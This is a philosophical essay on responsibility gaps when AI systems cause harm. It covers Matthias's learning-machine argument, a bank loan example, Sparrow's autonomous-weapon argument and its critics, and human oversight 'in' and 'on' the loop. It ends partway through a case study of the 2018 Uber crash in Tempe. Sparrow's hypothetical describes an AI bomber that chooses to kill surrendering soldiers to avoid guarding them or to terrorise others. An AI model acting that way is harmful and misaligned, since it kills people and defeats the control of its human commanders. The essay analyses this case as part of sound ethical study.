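# Responsibility gaps and human accountability for decisions made with AI

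## What a responsibility gap is and when a person is responsible

A responsibility gap arises when an AI system causes harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), in discussing machines that keep learning while in use. Philosophers and lawyers have since disagreed about such gaps. Some think they are real and will spread as software makes more decisions. Others think someone is responsible in nearly every case, usually the person or firm that deployed or supervised the system. Who is right depends a good deal on what "responsible" means.

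In an invented example, a woman who runs a delivery business asks her bank for a loan to replace a van. The bank scores applications with a model, a program that has learned from the records of past borrowers, and the model recommends refusing hers. A clerk looks at the recommendation and clicks to approve it, and the bank refuses the loan. The refusal is a mistake, because she would have repaid, and without the van she loses her largest customer. The model had learned to mark down people who had moved house twice in two years, as she had. Nobody at the bank or at the company that supplied the model had written this rule or knew of it.

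### What the word can mean

The clerk, the manager who bought the model, and the woman's two moves all helped cause the refusal. Causing something does not imply fault. Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), gives the example of a visitor who stumbles into a valuable Ming vase because a running child crashes into him. The visitor helped break the vase but is not to blame.

People also use "responsibility" to mean a duty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a lawyer has a responsibility to her client. The clerk likewise has a responsibility to read the file before he approves anything. Such a duty exists before anything goes wrong, even if nothing ever does.

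Blameworthiness, or culpability, means deserving blame for a fault. The clerk would deserve blame if he had refused the loan out of spite, or if he had not bothered to open the folder and it had held a page that plainly contradicted the score.

A person can be answerable for harm without being to blame for it. Duff points out that someone who drives into a parked car owes its owner an explanation, and that the owner may criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. He owes the explanation even if it clears him, perhaps because he swerved to miss a small boy or because the steering failed on a car he had maintained conscientiously. Duff thinks that in everyday morality we owe such answers even for harm we cause by faultless accident. So the woman can fairly ask the clerk why he turned her down before she knows whether he did something wrong, and he may have a good answer.

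That leaves liability, the legal duty to compensate or be punished. Duff also uses the word for moral blame, but keeping it to the law makes it easier to see that liability can exist without fault. Under a British drugs act of 1964, a man who reasonably believed that he was carrying baking powder was guilty if the powder was a prohibited drug. Duff thinks this unjust. The 1971 act that replaced it let the accused escape conviction by proving that he neither knew nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, what he had. In Duff's terms, answerability under the new act was strict but liability was not, because once the prosecution had shown possession, the accused had to explain himself, but a good explanation saved him. Duff is writing about crime, but a legislature could treat the bank in either way. It could make the bank pay for every wrongful refusal, or make it pay unless it can show that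 it took proper care with the model.

### The control and knowledge conditions

A person who causes harm does not always deserve blame. Philosophers usually name two further conditions, an idea that Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, a lecture on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, traces back at least to Aristotle. The person must have been able to influence the outcome (the control condition) and must have known, or should have known, what might happen (the knowledge condition). Duff's visitor does not meet the control condition when the child knocks him over. He would not meet the knowledge condition if he opened a door and hit the vase, which somebody had just put behind it.

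The clerk has no control if his click only records that he has seen a refusal the software has already sent. He has very little if bank policy requires a manager's signature to overturn a score and the manager never signs. Often his control is harder to judge, because a clerk with two hundred files to clear in a day can overturn the decision in any one of them but cannot look properly into each.

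Knowledge is more complicated than it sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), there are four things of which a blameworthy person plausibly has to be aware, and the clerk could lack any of them:

- what he is doing: he thinks that his click passes the file to a colleague, when in fact it sends the refusal;
- its moral significance: he has no idea that the score penalises people for something irrelevant;
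- its consequences: he does not realise that a refusal could cost her a customer;
- the alternatives: nobody has told him that he may send doubtful cases to a senior lender.

Philosophers dispute the details, and the last item more than the rest.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person. If the clerk skipped the training session on the model's errors, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for not knowing about them and therefore, indirectly, for the refusal. But Michael Zimmerman and others hold that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person did while fully aware that it was wrong. People rarely skip training with that awareness, so this view excuses many of them. Critics give the example of a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds her the wrong food. The babysitter seems to be at fault even though she was not thinking of the danger.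 On the critics' view, the clerk is to blame if he could have found out about the errors and had reason to, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by "should have known".

### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. Whoever operates a machine as its manufacturer specifies accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. A man who burns down his house with a candle that worked normally is to blame, but if the candle exploded, its maker is responsible. Matthias thinks this is fair because responsibility requires control, and the operating manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do, so that the operator can predict it and decide how to use it. As an example of lost control, he imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio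 signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle drops into a hole, neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and society bears the loss.

A manual cannot describe how a machine will behave if the machine changes itself. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer designed the method of learning, but the lift changed its own settings after installation in response to its passengers, and the manufacturer could neither foresee nor prevent this wait. It may be possible to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but the lift could still make an error on any given day, so Matthias thinks such a proof does not help decide who is responsible.

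He then traces how programmers lost control as programming developed. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct every instruction. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from a stored list of rules, she may not know the order in which the machine will apply the rules, but she can still read them. An artificial neural network has no list of rules to read. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units, and an engineer can find out what it has learned only by giving it test cases. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error while it is working, so test results go out of date, and the designer has to permit errors because the system improves by making them. Software agents act where their maker may not be watching.

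The argument's other two premises are that people often cannot supervise these machines as they run, and that society will not give them up because simpler programs cannot do the same work. The conclusion is that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer or the operator for a growing class of harms. In 2007, Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

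The bank's model fits this description if it keeps learning from each month's repayments. When the supplier delivered the model, moving house had no effect on the score, and the model learned the penalty later from the bank's own records. If the supplier had frozen the model before delivery, it would fit less well, because the bank would have had time to test a fixed model, though its staff still could not have worked out the reasons for a score from the model's connections.

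I think a critic or a court would have reason to doubt the step from "nobody could predict this error" to "nobody is responsible for it".

 

Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. Some philosophers think that to be responsible, a person must have foreseen the very kind of harm that happened, while others think it enough that she foresaw harm of some sort. On the looser standard, the manager who bought the model would struggle to deny responsibility. She could not have guessed that it would penalise house moves, but she knew that it would wrongly refuse some sound applicants. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply this standard to a car company's manager who knowingly puts on the road a vehicle that nobody can sufficiently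 predict. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues similarly about control, saying that Matthias requires full and direct control when partial or indirect control is enough. These arguments make a strong case that managers are responsible, but a weaker case that the clerk is, since the clerk chose neither the model nor its error rate.

Part of the disagreement over responsibility gaps is about what makes someone responsible. Matthias assumes that facts about control and knowledge settle this, whatever anyone feels about it. Peter Strawson had argued in 1962 that our practices of resentment, gratitude and blame make people responsible. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), sorted a sample of recent writers by this difference and found nobody who took Strawson's side and also believed in the gap. If it is fitting to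 resent a bank for what its model does, a follower of Strawson can say that the bank is responsible. This argument depends on when resentment is fitting, since small children would not become responsible if most people began to blame them.

### Four gaps

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that people strongly feel somebody must bear and the amount they can assign under the leading theories. A storm that destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution leaves no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect someone to be to blame. Gaps can also occur without computers. Da Silva cites Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts punished no one as much as seemed appropriate.

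Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise think that bureaucracies and companies can produce gaps even without a learning machine. They distinguish four kinds of gap. Matthias described the one they call the culpability gap, in which something wrong happens and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The clerk could not see how the score was produced, the supplier could not foresee what went wrong, and the manager had tested the model carefully before she bought it. The problem gets worse as more people are involved. For one automated car, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, the other drivers whose data the system uses, and three public agencies. They argue that people who can rely on an excuse have less reason to take care, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation.

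John Danaher, of the University of Galway, thinks that a responsibility gap is sometimes welcome. He argues that when doctors had to allocate ventilators early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a machine could have spared them the moral stain of a tragic choice. Matthias rejected the idea in a 2023 interview, The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*. He said that an AI system only looks impartial because we cannot see how it reaches its decisions, and that he would rather trust dice. Danaher's argument would not help the bank, because refusing a loan to a woman who would have repaid it is simply an error, not a tragic choice.

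The moral accountability gap opens when people lose the ability to explain their own conduct to one another, which can happen even when nobody has done wrong. The woman asks the clerk why he refused her, and he can only tell her the score. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses software to reach a diagnosis and cannot give the patient the reasons for it. One cause is that neural networks are hard to interpret. Another is commercial secrecy, since a supplier may keep what it does know from the bank.

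Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. Unlike a private bank's clerk, a clerk at a state agency that lends to small firms has this duty. Years ago he would have met the applicant and used his own judgement. Now much of that discretion lies with the people who turned the lending rules into software and chose the data, often at a private contractor, and the public seldom sees their work. Virginia Eubanks has described contractors for welfare systems in some American states who could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes.

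The active responsibility gap concerns what people do before any harm occurs. The clerk may believe that catching errors is the supplier's job. Or he may know that it is his own job but lack the training to do it or the courage to annoy a manager who dislikes delays.

Da Silva objects to putting all this under one name. If the supplier made every score explainable, the woman would learn about the house moves, but there might still be nobody to blame. Khomkhunsorn objects instead to the idea of a gap in blame. Some harms are nobody's fault, as when an attentive driver hits a pedestrian who darts into the road, and he thinks somebody had enough control to be blamed for the rest. He worries about gaps in accountability and active responsibility. Da Silva is right that closing one gap can leave another open, but the gaps also affect each other. For example, a clerk whom the bank has trained to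 question scores, and who knows that he must, has few excuses left for failing to do so.

### Putting a person in the loop

An obvious remedy is to have a person oversee the machine, and standard terms describe how much control that person has. A human is in the loop if he must approve each action, as the clerk must before a refusal goes out. He is on the loop if refusals go out automatically while he watches and can stop them. He is out of the loop if he can neither approve nor stop a refusal and learns of it only when the customer complains.

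A clerk who can stop the refusal and has the file in front of him seems to supply the control and knowledge that Matthias found missing. Matthias considered this remedy for a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, but rejected it because nobody would need the program if an expert could check every diagnosis. His other reasons are better than this one, which overlooks that a bank may want a model for its speed and still employ clerks.

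A person overseeing a machine may be unable to act in time. Nobody can direct sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building by hand, and a clerk monitoring an automated system has only nominal control if letters go out faster than he can read them. The machine may also work from more information than the person has. A credit score draws on data from thousands of borrowers the clerk has never met, so when he disagrees with it, he cannot easily tell whether he or the score is wrong.

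Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence or to miss what the machine misses, adds to the difficulty. For example, the clerk might approve the refusal although the applicant's accounts show a healthy business, or pass a forged payslip because the software raised no warning. Khomkhunsorn borrows Mary Cummings's idea of a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people feel that the outcome was not entirely theirs. Such worries motivate the demand for meaningful human control, which roughly means enough control that a system's actions follow human reasons and somebody can trace them to a responsible person.

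Matthias says that supervision can be impossible in principle or for economic reasons, and he treats the two alike. They should be treated differently. People could not keep up with the lifts however many staff were hired. The clerk has two hundred files a day because somebody at the bank set that number. That person could have chosen a lower one, and could have foreseen that the clerk would approve mistakes.

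## Sparrow's killer robot and the replies to it

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues that armies should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible for a wrongful killing. He was writing while the United States Army was planning a force that would rely heavily on robots. His concern was weapons that would choose their own targets. The drones and cruise missiles of the day worried him no more than other long-range weapons did.

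In Sparrow's example, an artificial intelligence flying a bomber attacks a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the targeting worked, the orders were clear, and the machine had full knowledge of the situation, so the bombing was not a mistake. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or it may have wanted to frighten the enemy soldiers who were watching. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial for the machine's decision.

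### The argument

His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, it is unfair to hold its designers and programmers responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. It is also unfair to hold the officer who ordered its use responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
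5. Therefore armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow uses "autonomous" in a more demanding sense than is usual for weapons. He means machines that act for reasons, where the reasons depend on internal states that work like beliefs and desires, and the machine can revise those states as it learns. This makes the machines somewhat unpredictable, though not random. He also holds that if an agent's action is truly its own, nobody else is responsible for it. He leaves open how autonomous any real machine will become, and claims only that the responsibility of the people around it shrinks as its autonomy grows.

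The premise that someone must be responsible comes from *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory about how armies fight rather than whether they should have gone to war. Sparrow thinks we owe it even to an enemy that someone takes responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that an army which drops this requirement treats him like vermin. The dead man's relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible for a death, but he objects to weapons that usually have this result. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason, because chance determines who steps on them.

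It would be fair to blame the programmers if they had been negligent, but Sparrow thinks they need not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and the army then accepts that risk by using it. More importantly, as Matthias had argued, a machine that learns may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

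The officer is a better candidate, because she knew the weapon might go wrong and sent it anyway. Armies already hold whoever decided to fire a shell responsible if it lands off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But armies expect autonomous weapons to be more accurate than shells, so he thinks their autonomy must be more than a tendency to miss. It must mean that the officer's orders influence what the machine does without determining it. He concludes that if the machine really chooses its targets, the officer is not responsible for the choice. He admits that the sense in which the machine could choose otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious".

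Sparrow argues that we cannot hold the machine responsible, because we can hold responsible only what we can punish, and we cannot punish a thing that cannot suffer. Most of his critics accept this, though a few philosophers think we could blame a robot without feelings.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes his own decisions, so his commander does not control him, but he does not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow says this has little to do with reliability, since a child assassin might kill a particular man more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height. He expects robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future, too independent for the commander to be responsible for them and too limited to be responsible themselves. An army could decide to hold the officer responsible anyway, but it would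 then meet its obligation to the enemy by being unjust to its own officer. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who has to answer for them.

### Does someone have to be responsible for every death?

In civilian life we do not look for someone to blame each time a well-made machine kills. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the same holds in war. Their main example is a bridge. An engineer has to build it to a required standard, an official inspects it, and drivers have to obey the weight limit. If it falls because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame and the inspector probably is too. If it was meant for five tons and falls because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is to blame. But if it falls in a flood of a kind that engineers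 expect once in three hundred years, nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough would have used up money that could do more good elsewhere.

Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability a tolerance level. Sometimes one failure does not show whether a product meets it. They suppose that no more than one in a thousand people who take the malaria drug mefloquine should hallucinate. A patient who hallucinates cannot tell from his own case whether the drug exceeds that rate. The company that sells it may owe him compensation, because it knew the drug could cause serious harm. But if the drug meets the standard and is valuable overall, the company is not to blame.

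A regulator could treat weapons in the same way. If the right standard allowed a robot to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants, and engineers and officers met their obligations, nobody would be to blame for the civilian deaths. Simpson and Müller accept that this is a gap in blameworthiness, but they think it can be permissible.

The obvious objection is that the civilians never agreed to the arrangement. Unlike people who cross a bridge, they run a risk for someone else's benefit, so that another country's soldiers can stay at home. To show when such a risk is fair, Simpson and Müller compare four policies, including two, E and F, that the philosopher James Lenman devised. Each starts with twenty million people who face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about forty will die.

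| Policy | Risk to each person afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than policy E, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die than they were at the start. Lenman thinks anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions they could justify to each person affected, and nobody could justify F to that million. Simpson and Müller argue that killer robots could be like G. If robots kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, every civilian is safer than before, and the soldiers who stay at home are safer still. Spreading the benefit evenly, as in H, would be better but is impossible here, because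 replacing soldiers with machines removes the soldiers' risk completely.

They therefore set two conditions. The robots must endanger civilians less than an all-human army would, and the danger must be as small as the technology allows. They note that experts disagree about whether robots will meet the first condition, with Ronald Arkin expecting them to and Noel Sharkey expecting them not to. They think robots could most plausibly meet it where there are few civilians, such as under water or in air combat, and against armoured vehicles, which have a distinctive shape and heat signature.

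Simpson and Müller compare the robots to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam could collapse, but the villagers are better off as long as a collapse is less likely to drown them than the floods were. The weak point of this comparison is its baseline, because villagers cannot stop the rain but governments decide whether to fight. Simpson and Müller concede that a government with such weapons may go to war too readily. The robots could then kill fewer civilians in each battle but more in total.

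Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, holds that the burden of killing must stay with the humans who decide on the use of force. Filler adds that if AI could reduce civilian harm, a commander who refuses to use it may also have dirty hands, meaning that she bears some moral stain even for a defensible choice. It is therefore hard to defend a ban on killer robots on the grounds that it keeps everyone innocent.

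Sparrow can accept much of what Simpson and Müller say about malfunctions, because he already allows for accidents. Their examples are a bigger problem for his premise, which is ambiguous. The drug company is not blameworthy, but it is answerable to the patient and may be liable. If Sparrow's premise means that somebody must deserve blame for every wrongful death, the bridge and drug examples are good reasons to reject it. If it means that somebody must be answerable, it survives, and his reasons support it better. The relatives he describes want to know who decided and why, and an officer can tell them this without being guilty of anything. But then he has to show that nobody is even answerable, which is much harder, since the relatives can reasonably demand an explanation from the officer who sent the bomber.

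Sparrow later developed the point about respect into a separate objection in *Robots and respect* (2016). He argued that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, either fail to express respect for enemy combatants or express disrespect. A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that this contrast between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory. Simpson and Müller had already argued that convention largely settles what counts as disrespect, and that people will get used to robots as they got used to self-checkout tills. People probably will, but they can also get used to disrespect, so this is a weak answer to someone who thinks the weapon is disrespectful.

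### Is the officer really not responsible?

Simpson and Müller also turn the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. They accept that when children kill, sometimes nobody is fully responsible. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller say that nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it. By contrast, Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, had children abducted, armed and led into battle, and he and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings that followed. Kony wanted those killings, but Simpson and Müller think negligence would have been enough to make him responsible, just as someone who lets a learner drive off alone is responsible if the learner crashes. They conclude that the officers, generals and politicians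 who send out a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible when it kills unjustly.

This is convincing if nobody has tested the weapon properly. If the army has tested it thoroughly and found it better than human soldiers, using it no longer looks like handing keys to a learner. But such a weapon may meet the tolerance level, and then Simpson and Müller can say that its failures are tragic and nobody's fault. To answer both replies, Sparrow needs a case where a weapon that nobody was negligent to use kills in a way that no decent standard would tolerate. The bombing of the column might be such a case. No regulator should license a weapon that she expects to kill prisoners for convenience, but a careful regulator might fail to foresee that this one would.

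Johannes Himmelreich (2019) thinks the argument for a gap wrongly assumes that the officer has no control over whether the weapon does harm. Roughly, she controls an outcome if it follows when she gives an order and would not have happened if she had held back, even if she does not determine how it happens. A man who lets a fierce dog loose in a playground has this kind of control over whether a child gets bitten, even though the dog chooses the child. Himmelreich assumes that the officer had a real choice, and that sending the weapon carried a risk of harm that keeping it back did not.

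Control of this kind is not enough for blame. A mother who sends her son out for milk could have prevented the accident he causes on the way by keeping him at home, but she is not to blame for it. The officer and the mother differ in what they knew about the danger. Himmelreich deliberately leaves the knowledge condition aside, so his argument stops the officer from claiming that the bombing was out of her hands, but does not show that she is guilty. She can still say that she had no reason to expect it, and whether this is true depends on how the army tested the weapon and what it told her.

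A defender of Sparrow might reply that whoever sent the bomber is responsible for sending it and not for what it then did. Sebastian Köhler connects the two by arguing that people are responsible in their dealings with AI because they use certain kinds of agent as instruments. On this view, an agent can make choices and still be an instrument, as Kony's child soldiers were when he used them to kill.

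All these replies become less convincing as the machine becomes more like a person, since officers are not normally guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit against orders. John Danaher made the general point in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a 2016 blog post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He wrote that the gap's plausibility depends on how autonomous the robot is. In the strong sense he discusses, an autonomous machine can act for reasons internal to it and in the light of its own experience. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent idea. This objection is understandable, since the bomber has to be enough of an agent for the decision to be its own, but not enough of one to be responsible for it.

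Sparrow's child soldiers show that there are agents like this, but children have wants of their own before anyone arms them. Simpson and Müller suggest that if programmers have fixed a machine's goals and it only works out how to reach them, its makers and users keep enough influence to be responsible for what it does. They might lose that responsibility only if the machine can choose its own goals. Simpson and Müller offer this as a conjecture, but it fits Sparrow's example well. A bomber that kills prisoners because its designers told it to save money has carried out a badly written instruction, and the people who wrote and approved that instruction bear some responsibility. A bomber that kills them to avenge other robots, another motive Sparrow suggests, has acquired a goal that nobody gave it. Sparrow's premises about the programmer and the officer are plausible only for a machine like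 that.

### Does any gap remain?

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer doubt that new technology leaves gaps that our ordinary ideas about responsibility cannot handle. Da Silva credits them with the idea that a gap is a mismatch. On their account, a gap can exist even when somebody is accountable, if that person is less accountable than the event seems to require.

This makes it possible to ask how large a gap is. Suppose the officer knew that the bomber had once attacked a damaged ambulance in an exercise, and sent it out anyway. She was reckless, but many people would still feel that someone should be blamed for murder, because they see the killing of the prisoners as deliberate. The officer deserves some blame, but less than they want to assign. Whether this counts as a gap depends on whether the killing really was deliberate. If people think so only because they imagine the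 machine as a pilot, they should change their minds, and the gap disappears. If the killing was deliberate, the gap remains.

Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in his paper *There is no techno-responsibility gap*. According to Da Silva, he argues that we can deal with some apparent gaps in blame through other practices, such as asking people to give reasons. The relatives can demand that the officer explain why she sent the bomber, the ministry why it bought it, and the manufacturer how it was tested. This is a good answer to relatives who want to understand what happened, but it does not help those who want someone to deserve blame. The explanations may also be incomplete, because the officer can say why she sent the bomber without being able to say why it attacked.

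### Would a gap matter?

Peter Königs accepts that there may be responsibility gaps but thinks we need not worry much about them. He holds that a gap can appear only when nobody has been careless or malicious. If someone has been, that person is to blame, and the machine's autonomy could not plausibly excuse them. So manufacturers and officers still have a reason to be careful, which is what people mostly fear gaps would remove. Marc Champagne (2025) quotes these reasons and rejects them in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*.

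Huzeyfe Demirtas takes a similar view, and the title of his 2025 paper describes the gap as "not new, inevitable, unproblematic". In an earlier dissertation, which Champagne also quotes, Demirtas compared a soldier who uses AI to one who shoots an arrow into a war zone. If the archer took all reasonable precautions and the arrow killed someone, she is not responsible for the death. He thinks a drone that mistakes a civilian for a threat is also a case of things going wrong despite every precaution.

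Champagne answers Königs mainly by appealing to what the words mean. A hurricane far out at sea may be no problem for anyone, but a calamity that bothers nobody makes no sense, because "calamity" implies that something bad has happened. He thinks "responsibility gap" works the same way. Responsibility is good because it discourages people from doing harm, so a lack of it must be bad. In his view, one can deny that gaps exist, but anyone who accepts that they exist must also accept that they are bad.

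This objection does not settle much. Champagne reports that Königs anticipated it and replied that if a gap is a problem by definition, he would simply say that there are no gaps. Champagne would count that as incremental progress. But Sparrow needs to show that a gap is bad enough to rule out a weapon, even one that would spare civilians. Many undesirable things are worth accepting for the sake of something better, and we cannot tell from the meaning of the word "gap" whether this is one of them.

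Champagne's argument about evidence is better. When a robot does harm, we usually infer from the malfunction that its maker was negligent. If the robot was truly autonomous, he says, the harm may have no link to anything the maker did, so the inference fails. He therefore wants companies to publicly accept the consequences before they release such machines. He and Ryan Tonkens have argued that a person can volunteer in advance to take the blame. A volunteer would give the victims' relatives somebody to address, but it is less clear that she would deserve blame as a wrongdoer would.

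His claim that nobody can foresee and limit what an autonomous robot does is too strong, though. He allows that an AI soldier will tend to pick the right targets, so its makers can estimate how often it will pick the wrong ones. Investigators can also look for negligence in test reports and ignored warnings, without inferring it from the harm. He answers Demirtas's arrow with the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which is loaded with little cartoon cowboys who pick their own direction, and asks whether we would blame a police officer for where the cowboys went. We probably would if the officer knew what was in the gun, so the example supports not issuing such guns more than it supports excusing the people who fire them.

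Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, goes further than Königs. Gogoshin accepts that AI systems produce gaps but denies that the situation is new or worse, because our practices of blame were already flawed and often harmful. On this view, the aims of the people behind AI matter more. Gogoshin cites Daniel Dennett's defence of blame and punishment, that they reduce wrongdoing by giving people a reason to behave. If that is their purpose, it does not matter that an autonomous bomber cannot be deterred, as long as the people who build, buy and launch it can be. Deterrence might fail if those people came to believe that the bomber's autonomy protected them.

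### The retribution gap

Some people want punishment to do more than improve behaviour. Suppose the state that sent the bomber compensates the families of the dead soldiers, apologises and scraps the aircraft. The families may still feel that something is missing, because nobody who deserved to suffer for the killings has done so. In 2016, Danaher called this a retribution gap. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a closely related objection to military robots, that there is nobody it would be appropriate to punish, and credits Sparrow with its fullest version.

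According to Gogoshin, Danaher worries that people may lose trust in the rule of law if the courts repeatedly have nobody to convict, because the public looks to the courts to manage its desire for retribution. Sparrow's worry about the officer suggests another danger, that a court under this pressure will convict whoever was nearest.

Steven Kraaijeveld responds by trying to debunk the intuitions behind retribution. Even if he succeeds, Danaher can say that the public will still have them and be angry. Gogoshin makes a similar point and prefers Königs's reply. Königs argues that the law can have good reasons to impose sanctions even when nobody deserves to suffer, such as making manufacturers more careful, and that these sanctions can satisfy the public's wish for justice. Whether they would is an empirical question. A large fine might satisfy people who mainly want the army to change its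 ways, but probably not a mother who thinks that somebody murdered her son.

Da Silva points out that a retribution gap is different from a responsibility gap. People can want to punish someone when nobody deserves punishment, and the right response may then be to resist that desire. So a retribution gap gives a government reason to expect anger, but does not by itself show that using the weapon was wrong.

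### Replies that need a human supervisor

Sparrow considered requiring a person to approve every attack, and the manager of the army's robot programme assured him that this would happen. Sparrow agreed that it would avoid his problem in the short to medium term, but he did not expect it to last. Combat is getting faster, and in air battles there may soon be too little time for a person to decide. The radio link to a supervisor is also an obvious target, and jamming it might disable a whole force. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, others will have a strong incentive to copy it.

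He also doubted that a human decision is enough if a machine has prepared it. He described research on software for fighter pilots that would turn radar data into moving icons, marking each object as friend or foe. A pilot who destroys a friendly aircraft because of a wrong icon makes the final decision, but has little choice except to rely on the software.

Some replies to Sparrow depend on supervision. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, says that automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but that we should not regard them as acting on their own. He thinks of them as collaborating with people who supervise them and have authority over them, and he looks for responsibility in those people. This works well for a drone whose operator is watching and can call it back, but it is harder to apply once the operator loses contact with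 the drone. The philosopher Seumas Miller would prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but thinks some weapons with a human in or on the loop may be acceptable. He does not think unpredictability alone rules out a weapon that learns, provided armies use it under restricted conditions.

Other replies do not require anyone to supervise the weapon after launch. On Himmelreich's account, an officer controls whether harm occurs because she could have kept the weapon back, even if she loses contact with it a minute after launch. Köhler's idea that people are responsible for the agents they use as instruments also applies from the moment of launch. Simpson and Müller's reply requires engineers to build to a standard, regulators to enforce it and officers to stay within it, but nobody has to watch each attack. Tigard's reply depends partly on supervision, because an officer can explain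 a launch she did not supervise but may be unable to explain a particular death unless someone was watching.

Sparrow mentions no supervisor in his example. The officer could have prevented the bombing by grounding the aircraft, and so could the government that bought it, but as far as we know neither expected it to kill prisoners. Sparrow does not say whether they had reason to think it might, although the officer's guilt depends largely on this. A court would have nobody to try except the officer, and nobody can tell the prisoners' relatives why the machine chose to attack.

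Suppose instead that she was on the loop, with a live picture and a button to call off the attack. If she could see the soldiers' hands in the air and had a minute to press the button, she would be to blame for not pressing it. If she had two seconds, or if her screen showed only icons the software had marked as hostile, she would be in much the same position as the clerk with two hundred files.

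## Two crashes under a human driver's supervision: Uber in Tempe, Tesla in Key Largo

Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee were each behind the wheel of a car that could steer and control its own speed, and they had to watch it and take over if it went wrong. Both looked away, and a woman died in each crash. Vasquez, who was testing a car for Uber, was convicted of a crime, but prosecutors never charged the company. McGee was driving his own Tesla, and a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

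The outcomes conflict less than they seem to, because the two cases were in different kinds of court. Vasquez faced a criminal court, which decides whether a defendant is guilty, while Tesla faced a civil jury, which can divide fault among several parties and set damages.

### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, which was driving at the time. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

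The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records and a camera pointed at the driver's seat. The following timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
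|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; system classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
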